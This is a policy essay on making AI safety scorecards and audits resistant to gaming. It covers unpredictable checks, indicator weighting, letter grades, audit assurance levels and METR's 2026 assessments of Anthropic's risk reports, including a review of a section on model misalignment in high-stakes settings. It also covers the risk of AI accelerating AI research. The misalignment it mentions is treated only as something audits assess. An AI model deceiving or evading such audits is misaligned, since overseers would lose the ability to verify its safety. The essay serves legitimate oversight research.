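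Unpredictable checks work best against tricks that help with only one item. Suppose the paint factory can make one of its six outfalls look clean for $1,000, or clean all six properly for $4,000. If the conservation group always samples the same outfall, the trick is cheaper. If the group picks one at random on the day, the factory would have to spend $6,000 on tricks to be sure of passing, so cleaning all six properly is cheaper.

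Secrecy also hurts honest companies. They can't work toward an indicator they don't know about, and they can't easily dispute a mark if the rater won't show them the question. If the indicators change every year, nobody can tell whether a company has changed. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* shows that the Honda CR-V and Toyota RAV4 earned only an acceptable rating when IIHS replaced its side-impact test with a harder one. A reader who remembered their better grades from the easier test might conclude that the cars had got worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the same problem.

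A rater that changes its indicators can make scores easier to compare across years by keeping a fixed core and changing only the rest, or by scoring every company on both the old and new versions for a year. If companies average 60 on the old version and 50 on the new one that year, the ten-point drop comes from the change in indicators.

Private safety questions for AI models are hard to keep secret because the developer usually runs the model on its own computers and could record the questions. The rater would have to keep writing new ones or get the developer to agree not to store them.

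### Weights that allow for gaming

Changing the weights on indicators costs raters much less. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, the economist Ian Ball asked which weights make a score most accurate when companies know the formula and can distort some indicators more easily than others. The best formula discourages distortion by giving some indicators less weight than their accuracy alone would justify. It gives others more weight to keep the score right on average.

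A simplified example has two indicators, the paint factory's own report and the group's river samples. Each measures the factory's true quality with a random error of variance 1. Nobody can distort the samples, but factories distort the report more when it counts for more:

report = true quality + error + weight × gaming ability

Let gaming ability vary between factories with a variance of 4, and let the two weights add up to 1. If the report's weight is w, the variance of the error in the final score is

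w² + (1 − w)² + 4w⁴

| Weight on the factory's own report | Error in the score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.34 (the best choice) | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

It would be best to give the report and the samples equal weight if there were no gaming. Gaming means the group should trust the report less, but ignoring it would be worse than trusting it as much as the samples.

Ball also found that readers can be better off if they see only the total. A reader who sees both numbers will use whatever weight best fits the data once the reports are in, which here is about 0.39. Factories that expect this will distort their reports more. By publishing only the total, the group can hold the weight at 0.34. The gain is small in this example, and outsiders can't check a rater that hides its data. Ball's model also takes each company's quality as given, so it shows how to make a score accurate but doesn't show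 how to make companies improve.

For an AI scorecard, the result suggests giving little weight to signatures and more to tests run by someone other than the developer. The AI Safety Index lets each expert decide the weights, so nobody can check whether the experts give less weight to points that are easy to earn.

### Letter grades or exact scores

A rater must also decide how finely to report scores. Suppose a B requires 60 points and is worth $20,000 to a factory. At the prices in the earlier model, gaming two points costs $2,000, so a factory with 58 points will do it. A factory with 52 needs eight more, which would cost about $26,000 even with the cheapest mix of gaming and repairs, so it will do neither. Letter grades therefore concentrate gaming just below each boundary, as with the ambulances that supposedly arrived just inside eight minutes, and give everyone else little reason to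 improve.

Exact scores spread the incentive to raise a score evenly across the scale, but they report differences too small to mean anything. The Safety Index publishes both exact scores and letter grades. Letter grades may also make companies more willing to take part. In *Coarse Grades* (2018), Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen argued that a weak company that would refuse an exact score may accept a broad grade that it shares with better companies. The public can then learn more overall. That could matter for the Transparency Index, since most companies declined to submit a report in 2025.

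### Levels of assurance for AI audits

Even with these changes to the formula, a rater would not know what happens inside an AI developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants check a company's books. The audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use.

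Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of the most capable models, and level 2 soon for the leading few. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

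A public scorecard could use these levels without adopting the rest of the plan. It would give a level 2 audit more points than a level 1 audit, instead of only marking whether a company has an outside audit.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also recommends finding other ways to pay auditors but doesn't settle on one. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that already test or rate AI developers, including METR and SaferAI, and would presumably gain from more auditing, though they also propose a separate body to oversee the auditors.

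### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 shows how much depends on the terms of access. In May METR (2026) judged that a February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey about how people used the model. In September METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The largest project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

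| Published | What METR had to go on | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| September | 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit it |
| October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it (it did neither) |
| November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

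According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

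This mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for roughly that speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

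The public statement understated the acceleration but was not plainly false, so it was closer to selective disclosure than to misreporting. Anthropic did think its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

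An outside reader of the August report could not have found the discrepancy. Yet readers of METR's assessment have to take much of it on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but only Anthropic and METR can weigh it against the unredacted text. METR also did not try the unreleased models itself. It worked from records and interviews that Anthropic supplied, so the project might not have caught a company that set out to deceive it.

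### Auditors by 31 December

The White House announced that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The commitment is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, as "hire" suggests, their system will resemble Gujarat's old one. To follow Gujarat's new system more closely, the six companies would pay into a common fund, someone else would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a random sample of the work. Yearly random assignment might work badly for AI, since an auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments for financial audits for the same reason. There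 may also be too few qualified auditors without ties to any of the six.

### Fines for false statements

California's law on large AI developers, in force since January 2026, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a company with a one-in-ten chance of being caught would face an expected fine of at most $100,000 per violation, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a leading model. The embarrassment of a court case might deter companies more than the fine would.

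Penalties also work only if someone can discover the truth, so the same law's protection for whistleblowers may matter as much as the fine. Penalties do less to prevent vague statements or silence. Investors can sue companies that sell shares to the public over misleading statements in the offering documents, which adds some pressure. Anthropic acknowledged in such a document that it had met its threshold, but METR had published its assessment only five days earlier, so either the risk of lawsuits or the assessment could have prompted the acknowledgement.

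### Who has to open the door

A rater can change its weights, choose broader grades and test released models on private questions without asking anyone. It needs the developer's consent to test unreleased models, interview staff, read outside testers' full findings or learn when employees first used a model. METR got the date of first employee use from Anthropic.

A company that grants access can also withdraw it. Only a government can require every developer to open its records, assign auditors against a company's wishes or fine a company for lying. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed a call for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the material METR's readers could not see. Until a government takes a step like that, raters can at least mark which of a company's claims an outsider has checked and give fewer points for unchecked ones.
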